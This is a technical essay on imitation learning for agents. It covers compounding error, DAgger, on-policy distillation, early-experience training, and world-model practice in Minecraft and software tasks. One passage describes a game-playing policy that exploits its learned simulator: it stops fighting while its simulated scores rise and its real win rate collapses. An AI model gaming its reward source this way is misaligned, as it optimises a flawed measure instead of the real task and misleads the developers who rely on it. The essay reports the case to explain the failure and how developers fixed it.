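| 200 | 114 | 2 |

When mistakes are permanent, doubling the length of a short task almost quadruples the loss, which researchers call *compounding error*. Testing on unused parts of the expert's log would give the same 1% error rate in both columns, so the developer couldn't tell which column applies.

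The loss can also compound when mistakes aren't permanent. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In a simple version, the model should keep repeating the same binary digit but flips it 1% of the time. After a wrong flip, the digits stay wrong until another flip corrects them. Over 100 steps the model gets about 29 digits wrong, even though it is 99% accurate when given the correct previous digit. Later theory, including *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), disputes that cloning has to lose this much.

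### Asking the expert about the learner's states

To bring the loss down, Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy to imitate it.
2. Let the policy do the task and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

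The expert can take some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never reach. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. At the build company, the agent would attempt repairs in a test environment, and an engineer would review the records and note the right action at each point. If the agent had deleted the lock file, the engineer might write "restore it from version control", and the next agent would have an example of recovery.

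DAgger's guarantee is about errors in the states that the learner itself visits. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy has an error rate there that is close to the best a single policy of the same type could achieve on all the states collected. How much those errors matter depends on *recoverability*, u, which is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε now measured on the learner's own states, the extra cost is at most

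u × T × ε.

Suppose the learner does the first part of a task and the expert finishes it. Moving the handover one step later replaces one of the expert's actions with one of the learner's. At step t the two actions differ with probability εₜ, and when they do, the change raises the expected loss by at most u. Going from a task done entirely by the expert to one done entirely by the learner takes T such changes, which together raise the expected loss by at most uTε.

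With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 3 if the expert can always repair the damage within three steps. If a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is no better than for cloning. A build agent that edits the wrong file can undo the edit, but if it overwrites the only copy of a file, even an engineer can't recover it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that DAgger can't improve on cloning in the worst case. The guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss, which simple models can have but large neural networks don't.

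Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person steered around a track floating in space, and a linear controller learned from the images. The cloned controller kept falling off, and more recorded laps didn't help because they were all so similar. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned controller therefore had no example of what to do when Mario was pressed against an obstacle, and it often got stuck there. DAgger's early controllers got stuck in the same way, but the planner labelled those states, and later controllers learned to get free. They covered about 70% of an average stage.

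In a third test, on handwritten words, the model identified one letter at a time, using its prediction of the previous letter as part of the input. DAgger raised its accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong letter changes just a small part of the next input, so one mistake doesn't cause many others.

In the racing game, a clumsier driver might have recorded some useful recoveries by accident, but a developer who relied on those recordings would also train the controller on the clumsy driving that came before the recoveries.

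### A language model as the expert

DAgger requires an expert who is willing to label thousands of states. If the expert is a language model, labels are cheap. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model attempts a task, and a teacher model goes through the attempt and gives its own probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, usually by reducing this quantity at each point h in the attempt:

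Σₐ π_student(a|h) × ln[π_student(a|h) / π_teacher(a|h)].

This is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ. Suppose the student has just deleted the lock file. It would now edit the code with probability 0.8 and restore the file with probability 0.2, while the teacher would edit with probability 0.1 and restore with probability 0.9. If we treat each command as a single choice, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36. If training raises the student's probability of restoring the file from 0.2 to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04.

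Cloning the teacher's trajectories would not have taught the student how to recover from deleting the file, because the teacher never deleted it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring the method. A student trained on a teacher's text learns in contexts that the teacher often meets, which may not be the ones the student will meet.

Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it often gives only one score per attempt, whereas a teacher gives feedback on every token. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a distilled model reached 70% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed. In such problems, however, nothing outside the model responds to what it writes.

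### The era of experience

In both DAgger and on-policy distillation, the expert decides which action is right. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should instead learn from what their actions cause.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton describe recent AI as the "era of human data", in which models learned from text written by people and from examples and preferences supplied by experts. They credit this approach with producing very general systems, but argue that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know, and that useful human data are running out in fields such as mathematics and coding. In the "era of experience", agents would learn mainly from data they produce by interacting with the world. These data would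 improve as the agent does, because a more capable agent reaches situations that a weaker one couldn't.

Silver and Sutton expect these agents to learn over long streams of experience, perhaps lasting years, instead of in short conversations. The agents would act on the world directly and wouldn't have to reason as humans do. Their rewards would come from measurable results, such as exam scores or a resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton call it "prejudgement" when people rate an action before anyone has carried it out. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover good actions that the raters undervalue. For example, an engineer who dislikes deleting lock files might mark every deletion as a mistake, but a test suite would record whether the build passed afterwards.

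Their main example is AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems. It began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In a talk reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton made a similar point with a video of an infant crawling and examining toys.

The argument is mostly a forecast, and AlphaProof is a favourable example, because a computer can check a proof perfectly and a failed proof does no harm. Many tasks don't provide such a clear reward. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a website that accepts a form without showing whether the agent filled in each field correctly.

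### Trying other actions in the expert's states

The *early experience* method lets an agent learn from consequences without any reward. At each state in an expert's log, the untrained agent proposes several actions that differ from the expert's. The developers carry out each one and record the next state. For the build agent, they would return to each logged test failure, run the agent's alternatives, and save the resulting error messages. If the alternatives included deleting the lock file, the agent would have data on what deletion does.

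Zhang and colleagues use these records in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the agent learns to predict the next state s′ from the state s and the alternative action a, by minimising

−Σ log p(s′ | s, a).

It then trains on the expert's actions as usual. The same network does both, so the developers don't need a separate simulator.

In *self-reflection*, the model compares what followed the expert's action with what followed an alternative, and writes an explanation c of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action a*, by minimising

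−Σ log p(c, a* | s).

In a shopping task, for example, the expert might choose a blue shirt for $15 and the agent a red one for $30. The explanation would be that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget, a lesson the agent can apply to other purchases.

They tested both methods on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The results for the largest, Llama-3.1-8B, are success rates in per cent, except for SearchQA, which is scored by overlap with the correct answer.

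| Environment | Imitation only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
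| WebShop (shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On average, world modelling added 5.3 points for this model and self-reflection added 7.3. Both methods beat imitation for all three models in all eight environments, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. World modelling did well where the environment responds predictably, as in WebShop. Self-reflection helped most with tasks that have many constraints, such as planning a trip.

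The gains also carried over to unfamiliar situations. On a version of ALFWorld outside the training domain, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.3% with imitation, 78.1% with world modelling and 72.7% with self-reflection. In WebShop, training with early experience and an eighth of the expert demonstrations beat imitation on all of them. When Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents the same amount of reinforcement learning in three environments, those with early experience still scored higher.

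One comparison suggests that the observed consequences matter. Zhang and colleagues also had the model explain the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. Training on those explanations lowered WebShop success from 47.3% to 25.0%, whereas training on explanations based on observed results raised it to 58.2%. Training the model to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives raised it to 53.1% but soon became unstable.

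Early experience teaches an agent to recognise and avoid mistakes more directly than it teaches recovery, because the agent takes one alternative action and stops. It sees the error messages after deleting the lock file, but no expert shows it what to do next, and it doesn't try to continue. World modelling kept improving with more alternative actions, but self-reflection worked best with two to four, partly because a larger set sometimes included actions that would also have succeeded.

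### When mistakes are expensive

An agent that practises recovery has to get into trouble first, which can be expensive or dangerous. Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN* describes a crude alternative to Pomerleau's synthetic images, which involves switching learning off, driving off course on purpose, then switching learning back on while the driver corrects the error. This is slow and unreliable, and dangerous in traffic.

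Supporters can reply that an imperfect agent will make mistakes after deployment anyway, so it is better for it to make them first where they do less harm. This is often easy for software agents, because a company can copy a project, let the agent damage the copy, and restore it in seconds. Early experience also depends on being able to restore earlier states, because the developers have to return to each expert state once for every alternative action. A live website may not allow this, since an order the agent has placed can't always be cancelled.

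For irreversible mistakes, the reply is weaker, but practising recovery is also less useful. If even an expert can't repair the damage, practice won't teach the agent to do it. The agent needs to avoid the action, and cautious offline methods already discourage actions with little support in the log. The case for acting is therefore strongest when mistakes are common and an expert could fix them, but the log has no examples of the fix.

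### When the teacher is lost too

The other objection is that a student's mistakes can lead to states the teacher would never have reached, where the teacher's advice may be poor. If a student has half rewritten a lock file by hand, a teacher that never edits lock files by hand may do little better than guess at the next step, and the student would learn to copy that guess.

In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in ALFWorld, where attempts can last 30 turns. The divergence between student and teacher grew from turn to turn. In one case, the success rate of a student with 1.7 billion parameters fell to 0.3% as it learned from a teacher with 30 billion, which succeeded on about 40% of tasks. The growing divergence doesn't prove that the teacher's advice was bad, because the student may have been unable to imitate it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

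The proposed remedy is to lengthen the student's attempts gradually. In one version, the student first acts for a single step, and the limit rises by one step after every few updates. By the time the limit allows later steps, the student makes fewer early mistakes that could lead it astray. In the other version, recorded teacher actions bring the environment close to the end of a successful attempt, and the student finishes it. As training continues, the student takes over earlier and earlier until it does the whole task.

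Both versions raised the small student's success rate to about 24%. In another test, where the teacher had 7 billion parameters and reinforcement learning had already trained it on ALFWorld, a 3-billion-parameter student reached these success rates:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
| Cloning the teacher | 32.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 65.7% |
| Student takes over near the end, then earlier | 77.9% |
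| Student starts with short attempts, then longer | 81.4% |

The curricula also reduced training time by up to 32%, because the early attempts were shorter. For a 4-billion-parameter student that hadn't collapsed, they usually raised the average score across three benchmarks by less than two points.

Wang and colleagues also report that a student can beat its teacher. On 121 tasks chosen because the teacher had failed them, the teacher succeeded 6.6% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter student 20.7%. Choosing tasks this way puts the teacher at a disadvantage, so a fairer comparison is with a student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation, which succeeded 13.2% of the time on the same tasks.

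### Acting without an environment

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, address both objections with a method called ReOPD. They cut off a recorded teacher trajectory before some step and let the student write the next action. The teacher scores each token of that action, but the action is never executed. Training the student therefore needs no tool calls, and each attempt takes at most a quarter as long as in ordinary on-policy distillation.

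They describe the choice of training data as a trade-off. The difference between their training objective and an ideal one is at most the sum, over all steps, of

2B × (mismatch with the student's histories) + (average teacher error),

where B is the largest possible loss and the mismatch runs from 0 to 1. If the student trains on its own histories, the first term is zero but the teacher may be unreliable. If it trains on the teacher's histories, the teacher is more reliable but the student may never be in those situations.

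The mismatch grows with each step. If the student is 80% as likely as the teacher to take each recorded action, it is about 11% as likely to take all of the first ten. This ratio is the same kind of trajectory weight that makes off-policy evaluation unreliable for long tasks. Liao and colleagues avoid calculating it by training less on later steps, choosing each one 60% as often as the step before. In a long trajectory, the first three steps receive about 78% of the training.

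They tested the method on mathematics problems that allow the student to run Python code. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Teacher and student sizes | Teacher's score | Cloning | On-policy distillation | ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 4 billion | 55.5 | 46.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| 8 billion, 4 billion | 49.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| 30 billion, 4 billion | 62.7 | not reported | 51.1 | 52.5 |
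| 30 billion, 8 billion | 62.7 | not reported | 56.5 | 56.8 |

On questions that require searching Wikipedia, ReOPD and ordinary on-policy distillation were within 0.1 points of each other.

With on-policy distillation, the smaller student scored higher with a teacher its own size (55.1) than with the largest teacher, which has 30 billion parameters (51.1). *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that student and teacher need compatible thinking patterns. Liao and colleagues also tried recorded histories from models stronger than the teacher, and these made the student worse. They conclude that a teacher's guidance is best in situations it would reach itself. But for the smaller student, ReOPD's advantage over ordinary on-policy distillation was 2.7 points with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and only 1.4 with the largest, whereas their explanation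 would suggest an advantage that grows steadily with the gap between teacher and student.

*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) found that states from earlier in training can still be useful after the student has become unlikely to reach them, so newer data from the student aren't always better.

These results also weaken the case that an agent must act to learn recovery. In the first row of the table, ReOPD's student gained 11 points over cloning without seeing the results of its own tool calls, while the student that used the live environment gained 9. Much of the benefit of on-policy distillation in these tests therefore seems to come from the teacher correcting the student's own writing. A single action can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning and code, so the student can practise recovering from a bad line of reasoning before it runs anything.

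A student trained only on logged trajectories gets no practice in recovering after a bad command has changed the environment. This hardly matters when the commands are searches and short calculations, which rarely do lasting damage, but it could matter a great deal for build repair. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) points out that replay does not determine which histories are available to train on. If the teacher never deleted a lock file, none of its recorded histories will show the student a project where the file is missing because it was deleted.

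## The view that large models generalise to untried actions

A build agent that starts from a large language model has already learned to predict text from manuals, bug reports and forum threads before its developers train it on the company's log of 1,000 repair decisions. Some of that text is about deleting lock files, so people who hold this view expect the agent to know roughly what deletion does, even though nobody at the company ever tried it. If it doesn't know, it may have learned from other people's experiments how to find out, or its developers may be able to let it practise inside a world model.

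### What pretraining adds to the log

Although language models learn to predict text rather than environments, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. A bug report often records what somebody did, what broke and which repair worked, so it may describe the states that an expert's log leaves out.

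Much of this text also describes experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. A forum post about deleting a lock file also records an intervention, which Pearl calls "doing". The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what can be inferred from observation alone, so it doesn't stop a model from learning from such posts. The posts are a biased sample, though, because few people write about a deletion that went as expected.

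Even a rough estimate can be enough to decide between policies. The policy that edits 80% of the time and deletes 20% of the time could have a success rate anywhere between 0.48 and 0.68, based on the log alone. If there is good reason to trust a model's estimate that deletion succeeds between 10% and 40% of the time, the range shrinks to 0.50–0.56. The logging policy's success rate of 0.57 is higher, so the company can reject the new policy without a trial.

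Alibaba's Qwen team measured how well language models predict the consequences of actions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). They gave each model an agent's history and next action, and asked for the environment's response. A judging model compared the answer with the real response and scored it from 0 to 100 for format, accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, averaged 58. It scored 66 on software engineering, where the response mostly follows from the code, but only 37 on web search, where results depend on what is on the web that day. Newer models may do better.

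The Qwen team also trained a model with 35 billion parameters to predict such responses, then tested it as an agent without further training. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, whose environments were not used in this training. In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list. Before the training, it predicted that the mail server would select a delivery route first and then check whether the address existed, and it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would check the address first, and it added the address to the server's list of recipients. The training resembles the world-modelling part of early experience, except that the examples came from trajectories the team already had.

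### Learning how to find out

An agent that doesn't know what an action does can try it and see what happens. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn to experiment this way from recordings alone.

The environment has five variables, A to E, some of which influence others. The connections and their strengths change between episodes. The agent first gets five steps, enough to set each variable once and see what happens to the rest. It then has to make one particular variable as high as possible. The agent learned by behaviour cloning from the demonstrations of an expert program that does both parts well.

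In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated because other variables influenced both. In the test episodes, E depended most strongly on D, and the goal was to raise E. An agent that had memorised which variables matter would have left D alone, but the trained agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had produced the highest value of E.

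Lampinen and colleagues tried something similar with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a game in which the player experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture earns the reward. The rewarded feature was always one of two in the examples, and it was the third in the test. Chinchilla could still find it, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

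These agents did not know the effects of untried actions in advance. The demonstrations included setting D in every episode, and only its effect on E was new. The agent also had to run the experiment itself, since watching the variables wasn't enough in a follow-up test. A build agent with this skill wouldn't know what deleting the lock file does, but it might find out by copying the project, deleting the file in the copy and running the build.

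The expert program here started each episode without knowing the connections, so its demonstrations recorded how it found them, whereas the expert in the example of the prize and the frog already knew where the prize was and demonstrated no search to copy. A log of engineers who investigate is therefore more useful than one of engineers who already know the answer. But experiments in this environment carried no penalty, the systems were small, and the agent had an unlimited supply of demonstrations.

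### Diamonds from recorded games

If experiments on the real system are expensive, a developer can train a world model on the log and let the agent practise there. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap did this for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Their agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to obtain diamonds in the game after training only on offline data. Obtaining diamonds takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

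The log consists of 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with video and actions. Training has three stages:

1. One network learns to compress video frames, and another learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. Together they form a world model with 2 billion parameters.
2. The model also learns to predict the players' actions and whether they completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. This gives a cloned policy and a reward model.
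3. The policy practises inside the world model, which no longer changes. Each attempt starts from a recorded moment. From there the policy chooses the actions, the world model generates the frames, and the reward model scores them.

During practice, the policy minimises

½ × [average ln π(a|s) where the result was worse than expected] − ½ × [average ln π(a|s) where it was at least as good as expected] + 0.3 × [KL divergence from the cloned policy].

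An action becomes more likely if it turned out well in the simulator and less likely if it turned out badly. The KL term keeps the policy close to what the players did, so even the best-known example of this view also uses part of the cautious approach.

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
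|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, an earlier offline agent from OpenAI | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

VPT had learned from 270,000 hours of web video, with another model guessing the actions. Learning to predict video accounts for much of Dreamer 4's lead over ordinary cloning, but practice in the simulator raised its success rate for iron pickaxes by 12 percentage points. That practice also produced all of its diamonds, which it found in about seven games out of a thousand. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every Minecraft agent trained with an earlier version of Dreamer found diamonds while learning in the real game, though those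 agents had simpler crafting commands.

Mining diamonds was not an untried action, since the players had done it. Hafner and colleagues ran a more direct test of generalisation, in which they trained versions of the world model on all of the video but supplied the matching actions for only part of it. Actions for 100 hours, about 4% of the total, gave 85% of the improvement in image accuracy that actions for all the video gave. (The agent that found diamonds used all of the actions.)

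They then withheld the players' key presses from the training video of two regions of the game, the Nether and the End, which look very different from the main world. The model still got 76% of the improvement there. In an earlier experiment without any video of the Nether, it predicted scenes there poorly. The model could therefore predict what familiar actions do in a region where it had no action data, but it needed video of that region to do this well.

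### Simulated software and real robots

For language agents, the strongest evidence from 2026 comes from simulators that the Qwen team trained on more than ten million trajectories from real environments. The team used the larger simulator to simulate 4,000 environments on OpenClaw, a platform where agents do everyday computer work such as sorting email. The simulator's training had included no OpenClaw environments. An agent trained in these simulations improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the gain depended on the simulator's special training.

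The Qwen team also had the simulator invent fictional worlds, with web pages and search results, and trained an agent to look things up in them. The agent's score on WideSearch, a benchmark that uses the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same period. The team told the simulator to leave full answers out of its search results, which taught the agent to open the pages. An agent can evidently learn from a simulator that is wrong about every fact, as long as searching in it works roughly as it does in reality.

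Without such instructions, simulation didn't help on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of work with 32 software applications. The agent's score fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. It reached 36.1% when the developers used details from real trajectories to tell the simulator what was in the environment's databases, which permissions applied and which errors to produce. To simulate the build company's projects, a model would similarly need to know which package versions the company's server offers, and general knowledge of lock files wouldn't supply that.

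Robots have improved in this way too. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), the average success rate on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1% after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a rise from 39.2% to 55.8% on six tasks, with no new real data during practice. But its developers had first recorded 120 real attempts at each task to train the simulator. An expert's log wouldn't have contained these attempts or the mistakes in them.

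### Policies that exploit their simulator

A policy trained in a simulator earns reward for any action the simulator scores highly, even when the score is wrong, so it can come to rely on overestimated actions, as Q-learning does.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a case from a video game where two teams of heroes try to destroy each other's towers. When the developers continued training a policy in their world model, its win rate in real games fell to nearly zero within a few updates, while its results in the simulator kept improving. The policy was learning to stop fighting. The world model was accurate on the games it had learned from, but on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as there were. No measurement inside the simulator revealed the problem. The developers solved it by repeatedly retraining the world model on the policy's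 latest real games and keeping the policy close to the version that had done best in real games. Because this required new real games, the method was no longer offline.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a milder case. A robot's success rate at collecting pens fell from 72% to 64% after it practised in a world model trained on expert data, but rose to 88% after it practised in one that followed actions more faithfully. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so the fall is only two trials, but the difference between the results from the two world models is six.

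### Simulators that expect success

One reason robot simulators can be wrong about untried actions is that their training data consist mostly of successes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the robot's grip or releasing an object too early. They ran each altered version to check whether it failed, and collected 484 verified failures on one set of simulated tasks. A publicly released world model rated 79% of these as successes. It hardly distinguished the failing actions from the corresponding successful ones, giving them average values of 0.601 and 0.603 respectively.

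They explain how this can happen with a short proof. Suppose the log contains only one action for each situation s, which we can write π₀(s). Any model f(s,a) that predicts the outcomes then has a counterpart that ignores the action,

h(s) = f(s, π₀(s)),

and fits the log exactly as well. As with the two worlds, the log can't tell the models apart. The proof doesn't show that a large pretrained model will ignore actions, only that nothing in such a log prevents it.

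Xu and colleagues then trained the model on altered actions, both those that failed and those that still succeeded. In the main run, the share of failures it rated as successes fell to 30%, but the share of real successes it misjudged rose from 31% to 38%. Over four training runs, it rated an average of 38% of failures as successes. In a separate comparison, 140 failures made by altering demonstrations widened the gap between successful and failing actions to 0.124, whereas 140 failures from a robot policy's own attempts widened it only to 0.014. One likely reason is that the altered versions show different actions from the same situation. The improvement carried over partly to two other sets of tasks, but on a set of longer ones the model still did no better than chance.

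A larger model may not solve this. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 configurations of video world models and found that a bias towards predicting success was widespread and that larger models did not reliably follow actions better. However, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows a simulator generating realistic failures, such as a robot stopping short of its target, after fine-tuning only on successes. These are only examples, so we can't tell from them how often the simulator predicts failure when it should.

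In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and tested it on ten new ones. When shown a maze with a new layout, such a model may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. On the new tasks, its predicted frames were less accurate than repeating the last real frame. Planning with it still scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for random actions, so some of its knowledge transferred. Fine-tuning on 50 expert trajectories per task raised the score to 0.36. The model was small, with 350 million parameters, and they leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

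### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Developers can try to keep the policy away from the simulator's mistakes. *MOPO* (2020) does this by lowering the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

r̃(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − λ × u(s,a).

Here u estimates the model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. u often comes from training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. Suppose five models predict success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 for deletion. The average is 0.60, the same as for editing, but the standard deviation is 0.26. With λ = 1 and the standard deviation as u, deletion scores 0.34. The models were trained on 900 examples of edits and their predictions for editing are close together, so the agent keeps editing.

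*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes MOReL, a method from the same year that builds a pessimistic version of the environment. If the agent takes an action whose outcome the models can't predict well, the simulated attempt ends with a large penalty.

*MOPO* guarantees that the learned policy does about as well as the best policy that stays where the model is accurate, but only if the error estimate u is large wherever the model is wrong. Five models that start from the same pretrained network may share its mistakes. If they all wrongly predict 0.9 for deletion, their disagreement is zero and the agent deletes. Still, Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals, including how much repeated predictions of the same step differ, and each had a correlation of about 0.8 with the model's real error. They used new recordings of tasks from the training set, where shared mistakes are less likely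 than on new tasks.

A penalty also gives up some of the generalisation expected under this view. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict limit discards useful imagined experience, while a loose one lets in states that the model can't predict.

### What this view has to assume

The two-worlds argument still applies if, as optimists can reply, the log isn't the model's only evidence. It covers any two worlds that agree on everything the model has learned from, including its pretraining data. Suppose one company's private package server keeps old versions of every package, while another company's server removes them. The two companies' logs are the same, and so is the public text about lock files. If an agent deletes the lock file, the build tool can usually find a set of packages that work together at the first company, but the project may no longer build at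 the second.

The view therefore holds only if there is some record of what the action does in similar systems, this system responds in the same way, and the model bases its prediction on that record instead of on the usual success. The two-worlds argument includes none of these assumptions, but all of them are plausible for common tools with good documentation.

Developers can test the assumption on actions whose results they already have. The build company could remove all 100 reruns from the training data, ask the model to predict which of them worked, and compare its answers with the log. An average prediction near 30% wouldn't be enough, because a model that predicts 30% for every rerun doesn't help the company choose which builds to rerun. The projects should be private or newer than the model's pretraining data, so that the results can't be in that data.

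Good predictions about reruns would make the model's prediction for deletion more credible, but deletion changes a project in ways that a rerun doesn't. The company would have to test that prediction by deleting lock files in copies of its projects and running the builds. It could also change what deletion does in some of the copies and describe the change in the documentation. If the model still predicted the usual result for those copies, it would be relying on what is generally true of lock files rather than on how that particular system works.

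## Do small mistakes grow with the length of a task?

According to Ross and Bagnell's bound, a cloned policy's loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. The bound assumes a known error rate per step and doesn't describe how that rate depends on the log. Newer theory does, and its results differ by the kind of action. The loss need not grow with length when an agent chooses from a list, as a language model chooses words, but it can grow exponentially when the agent chooses a quantity, such as how hard a robot should push.

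### Counting attempts instead of steps

Suppose a cloned build agent differs from the expert on 1% of the steps in 100-step repairs. If the mistakes are independent, about 63% of its attempts contain at least one. If the mistakes are concentrated in as few attempts as possible, only 1% of attempts contain any. Ross and Bagnell add up the error rates of all the steps, so their bound has to allow for mistakes that are spread out.

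In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra replace this sum with q, the share of attempts in which the policy differs from the expert at least once. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the policy's loss is at most R × q, where R is the largest possible total reward. In all other attempts, the policy does what the expert would have done. The value of q is the same whether the expert or the policy is acting, since both go through the same states until they first disagree. A log of the expert's attempts is therefore direct evidence of how often the policy will differ from the expert when it acts on its own, and the bound has no factor of T.

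Suppose the developers choose among 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. A candidate that differs from the expert in more than 1% of attempts has a chance of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of matching all 1,000 logged trajectories. The chance that any such candidate matches them all is at most about 4%, whether each trajectory has ten steps or ten thousand.

Neural networks give probabilities instead of single actions, so the full result uses the *logarithmic loss*, which is also the usual loss for training language models. Training minimises

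Σ over trajectories, Σ over steps, of ln[1/π(a|s)].

The environment's part of a trajectory's probability is the same for every policy, so this amounts to choosing the policy that makes the whole log most likely. If the set of policies Π contains the expert's, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss compared with the expert is at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of trajectories and |Π| the number of policies. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 trajectories, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for success, the policy's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the expert's. The older argument gives R × T × ln(|Π|/δ)/n, up to a constant. For 100 steps that is 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. For a network with billions of parameters, the new bound is also far too loose to predict a success rate, but it shows that length alone doesn't make cloning harder.

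The older argument combines two effects that can each occur, but not at the same time if the set of policies is fixed. The error rate per step can stay near ln|Π|/n however long the trajectories are, but this happens when mistakes cluster in a few attempts. For a given error rate to do T times as much damage as it would in a one-step task, the mistakes have to be spread over many attempts.

### When length still matters

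Both can happen if the policy has a separate rule for each step, because it then has to learn T rules and can get each of them wrong in different attempts. Length also matters if longer tasks offer more reward to lose. Leaving out constants and the complexity of the rules, the bounds are:

| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward fixed, as in pass or fail | 1/n | T/n |
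| Up to 1 point of reward per step | T/n | T²/n |

DAgger can still do better than cloning when the agent uses a separate rule for each step and the expert can quickly repair a mistake. Nearly all practical systems, however, use one network for every step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that when all steps share one rule, no interactive method improves on cloning for every set of policies, even if each mistake loses only one point.

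An expert who sometimes acts at random is harder to copy. With n trajectories, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The loss still doesn't depend on the task's length T if the total reward is fixed. If each step has its own reward, the number of trajectories needed can grow with T² again, and asking the expert doesn't help in the worst case.

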